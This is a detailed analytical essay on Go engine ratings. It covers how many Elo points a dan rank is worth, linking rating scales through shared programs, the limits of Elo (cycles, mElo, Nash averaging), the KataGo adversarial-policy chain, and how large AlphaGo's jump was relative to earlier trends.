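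Fixing one player's rating doesn't solve this problem. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a baseline program's rating at 1000 and gives Elo ratings only as supplementary information. In preliminary experiments, the ratings of unchanged programs varied significantly when the researchers changed which other programs took part. They consider comparisons of Elo ratings between papers unreliable.

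*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that one KataGo network without search is at about 2738 on Goratings, the level of a weak professional. In games between KataGo networks, a search of 8 playouts a move adds 325 points, and 512 playouts adds 1,762. The paper assumes that these gains can be added to the Goratings estimate, which puts KataGo with 512 playouts at 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. If self-play had stretched the 1,762 points as much as the SAI scale appears to be stretched, the total would be about 3940, close to the top of the human list. That factor comes from a different program on a smaller board, so the calculation only illustrates how much of the 4500 depends on additivity.

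## How many Elo points is one dan worth?

DeepMind equates one dan with 230 Elo points, the lead at which the stronger player wins 79% of games. Other estimates run from about 50 points to more than 400. Some of this variation is error, but much of it arises because a rank is worth more Elo points among strong players than among weak ones.

### The 230-point rule

Silver and colleagues give the 230-point rule in a figure caption and cite KGS's page on rating mathematics. François Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* uses the same KGS source and values a rank at 148 points between 30 and 5 kyu (k = 0.85 in the KGS formula) and 226 points from 2 dan up (k = 1.3). A player with a 226-point lead wins 78.6% of games, which rounds to 79%, and 79% converts back to 230 points. DeepMind's figure is therefore very probably KGS's setting for dan players. If so, it comes from the server's rating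 system, not from DeepMind's own tournament.

The 79% needs powers of 10, but the paper mistakenly prints the win formula with powers of e:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\frac{e(b) - e(a)}{400}\right)}$$

where e(a) and e(b) are the two ratings. Taken literally, it would require a lead of 530 points for a 79% win rate. The tournament results confirm that the ratings use powers of 10. Distributed AlphaGo, rated 250 points above the single-machine version, won 77% of their games. Powers of 10 predict 81%, and powers of e predict 65%, which lies outside the paper's confidence interval of 70% to 82%. To keep the exponential, one would replace 1/400 with ln(10)/400, or about 1/174.

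*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. The paper gives the same formula with the same constant. BayesElo computed the ratings for both papers, so the misprint affects only readers who use the formula to turn ratings into win rates.

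### The ranks in DeepMind's table

The AlphaGo paper's table of programs lists KGS ranks beside Elo ratings, so readers can estimate a rank's value in Elo points without the 230-point rule.

| Pair of programs | Elo gap | Ranks apart | Points per rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go (5 kyu) to Pachi (2 dan) | 867 | 6 | 145 |
| Pachi (2 dan) to Zen (6 dan) | 590 | 4 | 148 |
| Pachi (2 dan) to Crazy Stone (6 dan) | 631 | 4 | 158 |
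| GNU Go (5 kyu) to Crazy Stone (6 dan) | 1,498 | 10 | 150 |

At 230 Elo points per rank, GNU Go and Crazy Stone would be 2,300 points apart. The figure whose caption gives 230 points per rank also has an axis of human ranks, and Labelle reads about 160 points per rank from its spacing. He also found a talk on AlphaGo that equated a one-stone advantage with about a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to 191 points.

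KGS shows only whole ranks, so GNU Go and Pachi, listed six ranks apart, could be five to seven apart. That gives 124 to 173 Elo points a rank. Pachi and Crazy Stone could be three to five ranks apart, which gives 126 to 210. Rounding alone therefore can't bring either estimate up to 230.

The ranks could be wrong for other reasons. They are the highest that each program reached on KGS, sometimes with a different version from the one in the tournament. They also come from games against people, while the Elo gaps come from games between programs. If Crazy Stone did better against people than against programs, its rank is too high for its rating, and the true value of a rank is above 158 Elo points.

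### The value of a free move

One rank should equal one handicap stone, so another way to estimate what a rank is worth in Elo is to measure how much a stone improves a player's results. DeepMind's tournament allows this for Pachi, Zen and Crazy Stone. DeepMind entered each program a second time with four handicap stones, which amounts to three free moves after allowing for komi.

| Program | KGS rank | Gain from four stones | Points per free move |
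|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 2 dan | 458 | 153 |
| Zen | 6 dan | 525 | 175 |
| Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 597 | 199 |

The divisor is easy to get wrong because the paper's caption and main text describe the stones simply as free moves, and only the Methods section accounts for komi. For Crazy Stone, dividing by four would give 149 points, and dividing by 3.5, as for a handicap without komi, would give 171.

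These gains are averages over many opponents, and results against single opponents vary widely. AlphaGo without rollouts won 74% of even games against Crazy Stone, but only 12% when Crazy Stone had four handicap stones. These win rates correspond to a lead of 182 Elo points and a deficit of 346, a difference of 528 points, or 176 per free move. The same calculation gives 181 for AlphaGo without its policy network and 218 without its value network.

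A free move for Pachi was worth between 47 and 220 Elo points, depending on which version of AlphaGo it played. The 47 comes from the policy network playing without search, which won 55% of its even games against Pachi and 35% when Pachi had handicap stones. The network was trained on KGS games, 35% of which were handicap games, so it may have coped with the extra stones better than a program trained only on even games. The 220 comes from very few games.

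Handicap matches between later programs have the same problem. In *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*, Vargo gave Leela Zero four stones and no komi against KataGo, and Leela Zero won 6–4. Another contributor, the European 3 dan gennan, replied that Leela Zero had trained only on even games with 7.5 komi, so the match couldn't determine the two programs' ranks.

In the forum thread *Strength as error distribution*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, reported that training KataGo for handicap games gained it about 250 Elo points when it gave stones, and that a later change gained more than 300 in some tests when it received them. Neither changed its strength in even games much. Wu estimated that such training could shift a three-stone match between two programs by 400 to 700 points, even if their even-game strength stayed the same. At 150 to 200 points a stone, that is about what the three stones are worth.

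### Why a rank is worth more to stronger players

A handicap stone is worth about 14 points on the board, and antti's KataGo estimates suggest that this value changes little from one stone to the next. How much a 14-point advantage raises the chance of winning depends on how much the final margin varies from game to game. Suppose one player is on average 14 points better than another, and the margin follows a normal distribution around that average.

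| Typical variation in the margin | Stronger player wins | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 64% | About 100 |
| 20 points | 76% | About 200 |
| 10 points | 92% | About 420 |

Strong players make smaller mistakes, so their results vary less, and the same 14 points decides more of their games. moha developed this idea into a simple model in which each player loses some points on each move, and the spread of these losses is about as large as their average. The spread of a player's total loss over a game is then proportional to the player's distance from perfect play. At perfect play the spread is zero, so one stone decides every game and the Elo value of a rank becomes infinite. Labelle places perfect play at around 13 dan, and gennan put it at about 14 dan.

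The model assumes that mistakes in the same game are independent. moha conceded that this isn't quite true, because when a player is weak in one type of game, many of their mistakes in it will be larger than usual.

Near the top of the scale, KataGo estimates that Black has a 44% chance of winning from an empty board with 7.5 komi, and a 6.2% chance if Black passes the first move. gennan converted the difference to 430 Elo points for one free move. Because KataGo was estimating games between equal copies of itself, differences between two programs' handicap training can't distort the figure. Wu added that the estimate reflects short searches of a few hundred positions a move, and that Black's loss from passing would probably be somewhat larger with longer searches.

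### What games between people show

People have estimated the value of a rank from tournament games since at least 1989. Pratesi describes how the East German Go commission kept the chess curve, on which a player rated 200 points higher wins 76% of games, but found that 100 points per rank fitted the existing stone ranks better. A player one rank stronger would then win 64% of games.

The EGF, the European Go Federation, has also used steps of 100 points since 1998, but its points are not Elo points. Apart from a small correction against falling ratings, its original formula gives a player who is D points behind a winning chance of

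$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{D/a}}$$

One grade is worth 17,372/*a* Elo points, and *a* falls from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan. A grade is therefore worth 87 Elo points at 20 kyu, 174 at 1 dan and 248 at 7 dan. The EGF says the change occurs because stronger players are more consistent.

This formula has an awkward feature, because a depends on the weaker player's rating. For a 1 dan against a 6 dan, it uses the 1 dan's value of 100 for the whole 500-point difference, which gives a gap of 869 Elo points. Adding up the five one-grade gaps between them gives 971. The EGF's replacement formula first converts each player's rating R to a second number:

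$$\beta(R) = -7\ln(3300 - R)$$

The difference between the two players' numbers then fixes the winning chance, as in the Elo system, so the gaps add up.

gennan gave this formula on the forum where Vargo posted, along with win rates from the EGF's records. A 15 kyu wins about 43% of games against a 14 kyu, a 1 dan about 36% against a 2 dan, and a 6 dan about 25% against a 7 dan. These convert to roughly 50, 100 and 200 Elo points per rank.

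An independent estimate from the same database agrees closely. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) quotes figures that S. Ravera posted on a French Go mailing list for the rating difference a player needs to win 75% of games. The difference is 400 EGF points between 20 and 6 kyu, 300 between 5 and 3 kyu, 200 between 2 kyu and 3 dan, and 100 between 4 and 6 dan. A 75% win rate corresponds to a difference of 191 Elo points, so one grade (100 EGF points) is worth 48, 64, 95 and 191 Elo points in those four ranges.

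The table compares these values with KGS's and with a formula that gennan fitted in 2020 to several sources.

| Level | KGS | EGF, original formula | EGF, replacement formula | Ravera | gennan's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 148 | 87 | 39 | 48 | 28 |
| 10 kyu | 148 | 116 | 57 | 48 | 44 |
| 1 dan | Between 148 and 226 | 174 | 106 | 95 | 93 |
| 6 dan | 226 | 232 | 187 | 191 | 175 |

The columns nearly agree at 6 dan, but at 10 kyu KGS's value is about three times the value from European games. Some of the disagreement must come from players with inaccurate ranks. Suppose a rank is worth 150 points, so that a player one rank stronger wins 70% of games. If half the pairs listed as one rank apart are equally strong and the other half are two ranks apart, the higher-ranked players win 50% and 85% of their games. The average is 67.5%, which converts to 127 points instead of 150.

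A contributor to the forum thread *New EGF algorithm implemented* objected to fitting the formula to recorded games because some players' ratings are inaccurate, and guessed that about 20% of players between 4 kyu and 4 dan have ratings wrong by more than 150 points. Labelle also expects such errors to lower the measured values, so the European figures are probably somewhat low, but nobody has published a correction for them.

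Labelle thinks that the original EGF curve didn't rise steeply enough. He is more critical of the American Go Association's system, which uses about 270 points for every rank. He considers that clearly too much for weak players. The points awarded on the IGS server imply only about 50 per rank, which he finds reasonable because the median player there is about 4 kyu.

Handicap games on the server OGS show the same rise near the top. OGS's *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020) covers 9.08 million games. The server's formula for converting ratings to ranks then made a rank worth about 38 points at 20 kyu, 72 at 1 dan and 85 at 6 dan. In full-board games with three handicap stones, Black won 44% both among players from 10 to 6 kyu and among players from 1 to 5 dan, but 85% at 6 dan and above.

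Those three stones made up a gap of about 260 points and gave Black a further 300-point advantage. Without komi, three stones equal 2.5 free moves, so each move was worth roughly 220 points at that level, well over twice the server's 85. The sample is only 33 games, but Black also won 66% of the 59 games with two stones.

### Why professional dan need a different spacing

The EGF sets 1p equal to 7 dan, at 2700 points, and places each further professional grade only 30 points higher, so 9p is at 2940. In the original formula, each of these steps is worth about 75 Elo points, so a 9p would lead a 1p by about 600 Elo points and the 1p would win about 3% of their games. At 230 Elo points per professional dan, the lead would be 1,840 points and the 1p would win about one game in 40,000.

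A stone is worth more at professional level than the 230-point rule gives. Labelle cites komi statistics from professional games in which one point of komi changed Black's share of wins by 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying the Elo value of one komi point by 14 gives 302 Elo points per stone, though he calls this a bold extrapolation. At about a third of a stone, a professional dan would be worth about 100 Elo points.

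No single number of Elo points per dan can be accurate, because professionals keep their ranks when their strength declines, and nobody can rise above 9 dan. In gennan's conversion table from 2020, Michael Redmond is at 3000 Elo points and Shibano Toramaru at 3500, although both were 9 dan. At those ratings, Redmond would be expected to win about one game in 19 against Shibano.

### One Elo gap under each rule

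A gap of 1,000 Elo points converts to very different numbers of ranks depending on the rule and the starting level. The last table starts from 10 kyu and from 1 dan on the European scale. A 1 dan differs in strength between systems. OGS projected in its *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021) that a European 1 dan would be about 1.5 stones stronger than an American one. For KGS, the calculation assumes that the value of a rank rises evenly between 5 kyu and 2 dan.

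Starting from 1 dan, the estimates from European games give nearly seven ranks, while DeepMind's rule gives just over four. If inaccurate ranks have lowered the European estimates of points per rank, the right answer is between the two. Starting from 10 kyu, the European games give 12 to 14 ranks, so a conversion at 230 points a rank is wrong by a factor of about three.

| Rule | Points per rank | Ranks from 10 kyu | Ranks from 1 dan |
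|---|---|---|---|
| IGS | About 50 | 20 | 20 |
| GNU Go to Pachi | 145 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Pachi to Crazy Stone | 158 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Free move, Pachi | 153 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Free move, Zen | 175 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Free move, Crazy Stone | 199 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepMind's caption | 230 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| American Go Association | About 270 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| KGS | 148 to 226 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| EGF, original formula | Rises with strength | 8.6 | 5.8 |
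| EGF, replacement formula | Rises with strength | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| Ravera | 48 to 191 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| gennan's fit | Rises with strength | 13.2 | 6.8 |

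## Can a player that appears on two scales join them?

Converting Elo ratings through dan ranks requires knowing how many Elo points separate adjacent ranks, and published figures differ. A player rated on both scales gives another way to convert, because the difference between its two ratings shows how far apart the scales' zero points are. GNU Go is rated 1800 on CGOS and 431 on AlphaGo's scale, so adding 1369 to any AlphaGo rating should give a CGOS rating.

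| Program | AlphaGo's scale | Predicted CGOS rating |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 431 | 1800 |
| Fuego | 1148 | 2517 |
| Pachi | 1298 | 2667 |
| Zen | 1888 | 3257 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | 3298 |
| AlphaGo Fan, distributed | 3140 | 4509 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | 6554 |

The figure for AlphaGo Zero is hard to believe. The highest rating on the CGOS BayesElo list in January 2021 was 4762, for a version of KataGo. With these ratings, AlphaGo Zero would lose to that version only about once in 30,000 games, although the two programs work in much the same way.

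An offset moves every rating by the same amount, so it corrects the zero point but not the spacing. If one list stretches or compresses its gaps relative to the other, the converted ratings are right near the shared player and get worse with distance. GNU Go is 4,754 points below AlphaGo Zero, about as far away as a shared player can be.

A second player rated on both scales would help test whether their points are the same size. If Pachi had a CGOS rating near 2667, the scales would agree over the range between GNU Go and Pachi. If Pachi's rating were 2267, the 867 points between the two programs on AlphaGo's scale would be 467 on CGOS, and no single offset could convert both programs' ratings.

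### Looking for a second link

The other programs in AlphaGo's 2015 tournament are the obvious candidates for joining its scale to the CGOS scale, but CGOS was offline from 2012 to 2015, as Yamashita notes. The tournament used the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which can't have played on CGOS before the shutdown. Any copy of Pachi or Fuego that played there before then was an earlier build running on its operator's own hardware.

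Zen and Crazy Stone appear on the CGOS list of January 2021, but as later versions. Zen-15.7 was rated 3999 and CrazyStone-18.04 was rated 4065, which would make the offsets 2,111 and 2,136. These are close to each other and about 750 points larger than GNU Go's. Both programs had adopted neural networks by then, so the extra 750 points mix real improvement with any disagreement between the scales, and the two can't be separated using the ratings alone. The second account with the same Crazy Stone network was rated 3618, which would give an offset of 1,689. CGOS had already tried to join two periods of its own history by merging the two Crazy Stone accounts, and Coulom judged that this fixed nothing.

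Programs with the same name are often not the same player, even in the same year. *Seventy-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2011) lists a Pachi that ran on 64 machines, using 22 cores of each, at about 1,500 playouts a second per core. DeepMind's Pachi made 400,000 simulations per move. In theory, the tournament version could make that many in a fifth of a second, and 26 times as many in five seconds. If doubling computing power gives a 65% win rate, as Grace roughly estimates, the two Pachis would be about 500 points apart. The true gap is probably smaller, because the benefit of each doubling shrinks as the power grows.

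GNU Go is the cleanest link available because its strength depends on a fixed playing level and not on the clock. CGOS uses version 3.7.10 and DeepMind used 3.8, both at level 10. However, DeepMind's rating of 431 for GNU Go may be too low. In the tables of Silver and colleagues, two versions of AlphaGo each won 99% of their games against GNU Go: one that used only rollouts, rated 1457, and one that used the policy network without search, rated 1517. A 99% score corresponds to a lead of 798 points, which would put GNU Go at 659 or 719 and cut the offset between the scales to about 1,100. The confidence intervals for the two scores are 97–100% and 95–100%, so 431 remains possible, but a few games either way could move the conversion by 200 points or more.

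### Links that can be checked

KGS ranks and AlphaGo's scale have more players in common. DeepMind gave ranks for GNU Go, Pachi, Zen and Crazy Stone but none for Fuego. According to the Fuego project's results page, its account Fuego19 reached 1 dan in March 2013 on a 16-core machine, and DeepMind's Fuego also used 16 processors. A straight line through the ratings of GNU Go at 5 kyu and Crazy Stone at 6 dan rises by 150 points a rank and predicts 1180 for a 1 dan. Fuego's rating was 1148, which is 32 points below the line. Pachi is also 32 points below it, and Zen is 41 below.

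This agreement is closer than we should expect, because rounding to a whole-number rank can by itself introduce an error of half a rank, or 75 points. Still, the five programs show no sign that the spacing changes much between 5 kyu and 6 dan. All of them are older programs without neural networks, so we can't use the line to judge what happens above 6 dan.

AlphaGo's scale was built to share Fan Hui's rating with Goratings. Lee Sedol is the closest to a second link. AlphaGo Lee, rated 3739, beat him 4–1, which would put him near 3500 on AlphaGo's scale, about 590 points above Fan Hui. Goratings rated Lee 2590 in July 2015. The whole list later rose by roughly 1,000 points, which puts him around 3590, or 680 above Fan Hui. The two gaps are close, but if Lee had won one more game, the first would have been about 760. If DeepMind also fixed Lee's rating when it fitted the 2017 scale, some of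 the agreement is circular.

### Do AlphaGo's own ratings add up?

Linking scales assumes that rating gaps add up, which can be tested directly with the results of AlphaGo's tournament. Silver and colleagues list a win rate and a 95% confidence interval for 76 pairings on a single machine. The Elo formula, applied to their published ratings, predicts a win rate outside the interval for 17 of the 76 pairings, while chance alone would account for about four.

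| Pairing (win rate is for the first player) | Predicted | Actual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo v. Crazy Stone with four stones | 89% | 77% | 69–84% |
| Full AlphaGo v. Zen with four stones | 94% | 86% | 77–92% |
| No value network v. Zen with four stones | 50% | 67% | 56–76% |
| No value network v. no rollouts | 80% | 61% | 52–69% |
| Policy network alone v. Pachi | 78% | 55% | 47–62% |
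| Policy network alone v. Fuego | 89% | 65% | 55–73% |
| Policy network alone v. Zen | 11% | 100% | 65–100% |
| No policy network v. policy network alone | 96% | 52% | 35–67% |

Eight of the 17 failures involve the handicapped programs. Full AlphaGo's real lead over Crazy Stone with four stones was 154 points smaller than the ratings imply, and its lead over Zen with four stones was 162 points smaller. The policy network without search is in five of the other nine failures.

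Among pairings with a decent number of games, the largest failure is between the version without a policy network and the policy network alone. The version without a policy network won 80% against Crazy Stone, a lead of 241 points, and Crazy Stone won 92% against the policy network alone, a lead of 424. Adding these leads, the version without a policy network should lead the policy network by 665 points and win 98% of their games, but it won 52%. Even at the most favourable end of all three intervals, about 340 points remain unexplained.

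All three results allow the same ranking, with the version that lacks a policy network first, Crazy Stone second and the policy network third. But no rating list can space the three so that the gaps between them match all their results.

### Cycles

When results form a cycle, the order of the ratings can't match them either. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, then A's rating would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's, which is impossible. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact condition for Elo to fit a set of results. For every three players, the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A, each calculated in Elo points from that pair's results, must add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors the sum is far from zero, and Elo gives all three strategies equal ratings and predicts 50% for every game.

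Their remedy is multidimensional Elo, or mElo. In the simplest form, each player has a rating r and two further numbers, a and b, and A's chance of beating B is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + a_A b_B - b_A a_B)}}$$

where r is in units of about 174 Elo points. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of everything in the bracket, so the two players' chances still sum to one. To describe a cycle, one can treat a and b as coordinates and place three players with equal r evenly around a circle. With a radius of 1.6, the extra term is 1.6² × sin 120° ≈ 2.2, so each player beats the next one round the circle in 90% of games.

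Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on seven versions of AlphaGo and on Zen, using DeepMind's published win rates. They picked out three players that seemed to form a cycle: Zen, AlphaGo's policy network alone, and a version of AlphaGo that searched with the value network but without rollouts or a policy network.

| Pairing (win rate is for the first player) | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
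| Value network only v. policy network alone | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network alone v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. value network only | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets two of the three likely winners wrong, and mElo gets all three right. Over all the pairings, the total error (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo. Part of that improvement is automatic, because mElo uses 24 numbers, three for each of the eight players, to describe 28 pairings.

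The evidence for this cycle is weak. DeepMind's interval for the value-network version against Zen runs from 12% to 77%, which matches two wins in five games. The interval for the policy network's perfect score against Zen matches about nine games. If the value-network version had won one more of its five games, it would have beaten Zen and there would be no cycle.

Those few games also affect the Elo column. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that once an Elo fit converges, each player's predicted win rates against all the others have the same total as its actual ones. Against the other seven players, those totals are 2.61 for the policy network, 2.17 for the value-network version and 1.81 for Zen, so the fit ranks them in that order. DeepMind's ratings, which also use the games against Crazy Stone, Pachi and others, reverse the order, with Zen at 1888, the value-network version at 1655 and the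 policy network at 1517. If the policy network had scored 8% against Zen, as it did against Crazy Stone, Zen's total would have been 2.73 and Zen would have come first in both rankings.

### Copies of the same player

Balduzzi and colleagues also object that adding copies of an opponent that a player beats raises that player's Elo rating. On Brian Lee's rock-paper-scissors server, from Yamashita's thread, the second scissors program raises rock's average score to 67%, while scissors averages 50% and paper 33%.

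The remedy is Nash averaging. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of programs, and each wants a mixture that the other can't exploit. Several mixtures may qualify, so the method takes the most even one, which here is a third rock, a third paper and a sixth for each of the two scissors programs. Every program scores 50% against this mixture, and adding a third scissors program wouldn't change that. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) describes using Nash averaging to choose which of ten teams of learning agents should serve as fixed opponents for evaluation.

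*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that mElo doesn't solve the duplicate problem, since adding copies can still manipulate it. Nash averaging does solve it, but may judge players on only a small part of the data. This is a serious drawback in Go, because when one program beats all the others, the mixture that nobody can exploit is that program alone. In AlphaGo's 2015 tournament, every program would then be rated only on its results against distributed AlphaGo. Since distributed AlphaGo won every game against the other companies' programs, Crazy Stone and GNU Go would get the same rating.

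### Wrong order without a cycle

Elo can also get the order wrong when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players, the best of whom narrowly beats the other two, while the middle one beats the weakest by a wide margin. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time. A's win rates total 1.10 and B's total 1.44, so Elo must rate B higher. The fit puts B about 89 points above A and predicts that B wins 62% of their games, but B wins only 45%.

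They give each player two numbers, u and v, and drop the ordinary rating. A's advantage over B is u_A v_B − v_A u_B. When the players have a consistent order, v can be made positive for everyone, and the expression can be rewritten as

$$v_A v_B \left(\frac{u_A}{v_A} - \frac{u_B}{v_B}\right)$$

The ratio u/v then works like a rating, and v like a measure of how decisive a player's games are. Human Go shows something like this pattern, since a one-rank advantage wins a larger share of games between strong players than between weak ones. Bertrand and colleagues report that this model predicts the results of real games clearly better than Elo does.

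They also class Go, with chess and shogi, among the mostly transitive games, where if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C. That supports keeping one number. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) covers the same AlphaGo tournament and finds no cycles among the AlphaGo versions alone, whose strength rises steadily as components are added. Even in the test above, 59 of the 76 predictions were within the error of the data. In Yamashita's thread, uurtamo argued that nobody should adjust a rating system to suit the eccentricities of its players. Dan Schmidt replied that its purpose is to predict future results, which will be hard to do with a single number if the players are eccentric in this way.

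A single rating for each Go program is usually enough to tell which of two programs is stronger. Joining two scales also requires the distances between ratings to be accurate, often over thousands of points.

### The KataGo chain

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* claims that KataGo with modest search is far stronger than the best humans. This claim shows how many assumptions can go into joining two rating scales through a shared player.

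| Link | Figure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Place the network without search on Goratings | 2738 | One number describes it against all human opponents |
| Add 8 playouts a move | +325 | An 87% score against itself carries over to other opponents |
| Add 512 playouts a move instead | +1,762 | Smaller gains from search add up |
| Sum the first and third figures | 4500 | A point between KataGo versions equals a point between professionals |
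| Compare with the best human | More than 600 ahead | Goratings has the right spacing at the top |

The starting point of 2738 is uncertain. The researchers describe the network without search as comparable to a top-100 European player in one place and as "competitive with top professionals" in another. The 2738 fits the first description, since it is 170 points below Fan Hui's rating in 2015. Top professionals are rated 3600 or more, and starting from that level would raise the total to about 5,400.

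The 1,762-point gap matters most because it is too large to measure with a direct match. The weaker side would win about one game in 25,000, so the gap has to be added up from smaller ones. Cauwet and colleagues measured a range of strength in two ways, by adding up the gaps between neighbouring players and by using the result between the strongest and weakest. Under Elo the two measurements should be equal, but in their experiments they differed. They concluded that Elo describes large differences poorly, and suggested setting a minimum and maximum chance of winning, whatever the ratings.

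A shorter comparison uses only wins and losses. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after a small part of its training, and ELF had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. A 20–0 score implies, with 95% confidence, that ELF would win at least 86% of such games, a lead of about 317 Elo points. This number is smaller but much harder to dispute, because the comparison assumes only that a program that beats ELF would also beat the people ELF beat.

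The paper's main finding is an exception even to that assumption. The researchers trained an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, and it won 95.7% of 1,052 games against a version searching 4,096 positions a move. That result alone would put the adversary 540 points above KataGo, at over 5,000 on the same chain. Yet it loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, but this cycle includes one of the strongest programs in existence.

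The adversary would never appear in an ordinary rating pool, but human experts have learned its method, which is to lure KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured. They can do this without a computer's help and beat KataGo consistently, although by the chain's figures the best professional in the world should win about one game in 38 against it.

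## How large was AlphaGo's jump, and did it bend the trend?

In DeepMind's 2015 tournament, distributed AlphaGo had a rating of 3140 and Crazy Stone, the strongest older program, had a rating of 1929, a gap of 1,211 points. Whether that broke the trend depends on how fast programs were improving before AlphaGo, which people have measured on several different scales.

### The published trend lines

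Grace estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over the long run, and she found similar rates in several sets of records. In the Ing matches, the handicap that programs needed fell by a little under one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in a single year and didn't change over another three. The KGS account Zen19 gained close to one dan a year, and the dates that Sensei's Library lists for other programs are consistent with that rate.

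She thinks that faster hardware and better algorithms contributed about equally. Her evidence on hardware includes a 2008 experiment with MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan. The experimenters started MoGo at 64 simulations a move and FatMan at 1,024, which made them about equally strong, and then repeatedly doubled both counts. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gains shrank as the simulation counts grew. A later study of Pachi found the same pattern, with smaller gains on clusters of machines that lacked fast shared memory.

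The research group AI Impacts measures progress in dates instead of ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs passed human beginners by 1987 at the latest and the best humans in 2017, a crossing that took more than 30 years. The British Go Association's history suggests an earlier start, since Zobrist's 1968 program could just beat a beginner and Diamond's was at 20 to 25 kyu in 1973. Programs gained 25 to 30 ranks in the 39 years between Diamond's program and Zen's 6 dan in 2012, or about 0.7 ranks a year, a little slower than Grace's one stone a year.

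Yamashita graphed the highest rating on CGOS. He described strength as rising slowly from 2006, when programmers introduced Monte Carlo methods, until 2012, and then jumping in 2016 with deep learning. The jump occurred only on the full board. He wrote that improvement on 9×9 looked very hard.

Miles Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* appeared the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016. Brundage cited a trend line through the older programs that Yamashita had extended in 2011 to predict that programs would overtake humans in four years, but he did not draw a new one. By Brundage's count, the prediction was one year off. A gain of one rank a year gives about the same date, since Zen was 5 dan on KGS in 2011 and four more ranks would take it to 9 dan, the top of the scale, in 2015.

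### 2006 to 2017 on three scales

The table shows the strength of the best program at each date on the KGS, CGOS and AlphaGo scales. Figures marked "about" are converted from KGS ranks at 150 points per rank, the spacing that fits the older programs in DeepMind's tournament.

| Date | KGS | CGOS, 19×19 | AlphaGo's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MCTS | GNU Go, 5 to 10 kyu | GNU Go, 1800 | GNU Go, 431 |
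| August 2010 | 3 dan | Slow rise since 2006 | About 1,480 |
| 2011 | 5 dan | Slow rise | About 1,780 |
| 2012 | 6 dan | Server stops | About 1,930 |
| March 2014 | 6 dan | Offline | About 1,930 |
| October 2015 | 6 dan | Offline | AlphaGo Fan, 3140 |
| January 2016 | 7 dan, briefly | Back in 2016, with a large jump that year | AlphaGo Fan, 3140 |
| March 2016 | | | AlphaGo Lee, 3739 |
| January 2017 | | | AlphaGo Master, 4858 |
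| October 2017 | | | AlphaGo Zero, 5185 |

On KGS, programs gained at least ten ranks in about six years, from GNU Go to Zen, but progress nearly stopped after 2012. The next rank took more than three years, and the program that reached it, an experimental version of Zen called Zen19X, reportedly used neural networks. AlphaGo has no KGS rank. At 150 points a rank, its distributed version would be 14 dan, but the KGS scale ends at 9 dan.

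The trend bends most sharply on AlphaGo's rating scale. GNU Go and Crazy Stone are 1,498 points apart, or about 150 points a year if ten years separate them. From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, the rating rose just over 2,000 points in two years. But the figures for 2010 to 2014 are KGS ranks, which use different units, and the ratings above AlphaGo Lee's come from games between AlphaGo versions.

Elo can also make steady progress look like acceleration. In gennan's fit to human games, a rank is worth 44 Elo points at 10 kyu and 175 at 6 dan. A program that climbed from 10 kyu to 6 dan at one rank a year would gain Elo about four times as fast at the end as at the start. The older programs in DeepMind's tournament don't show this effect between 5 kyu and 6 dan, so it probably explains little of the bend in the table.

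CGOS has no ratings for 2013, 2014 or 2015, the years in which KGS shows a plateau. A line drawn from the last CGOS point of 2012 to the first of 2016 would show four years of steady progress at a faster rate, but the KGS ratings suggest that strength stayed flat and then jumped. The restarted CGOS server also has no rating for AlphaGo. Its 2016 jump came from other programs that used neural networks, so it measures how much neural networks helped the field and can't be used to measure AlphaGo.

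### The jump in ranks and in years

AlphaGo's 1,211-point jump equals 5.3 ranks at DeepMind's 230 points a rank, or 8.1 ranks at 150 points a rank. At Grace's rate of one rank a year, that is 5.3 or 8.1 years of progress at once. At the plateau's rate of roughly one rank every three and a half years, it is 18 or 28 years.

| AlphaGo version | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Ranks at 230 | Ranks at 150 | Years at the plateau rate |
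|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, 176 graphics processors | 3140 | 1,211 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 18–28 |
| One machine, 8 graphics processors | 2890 | 961 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 15–22 |
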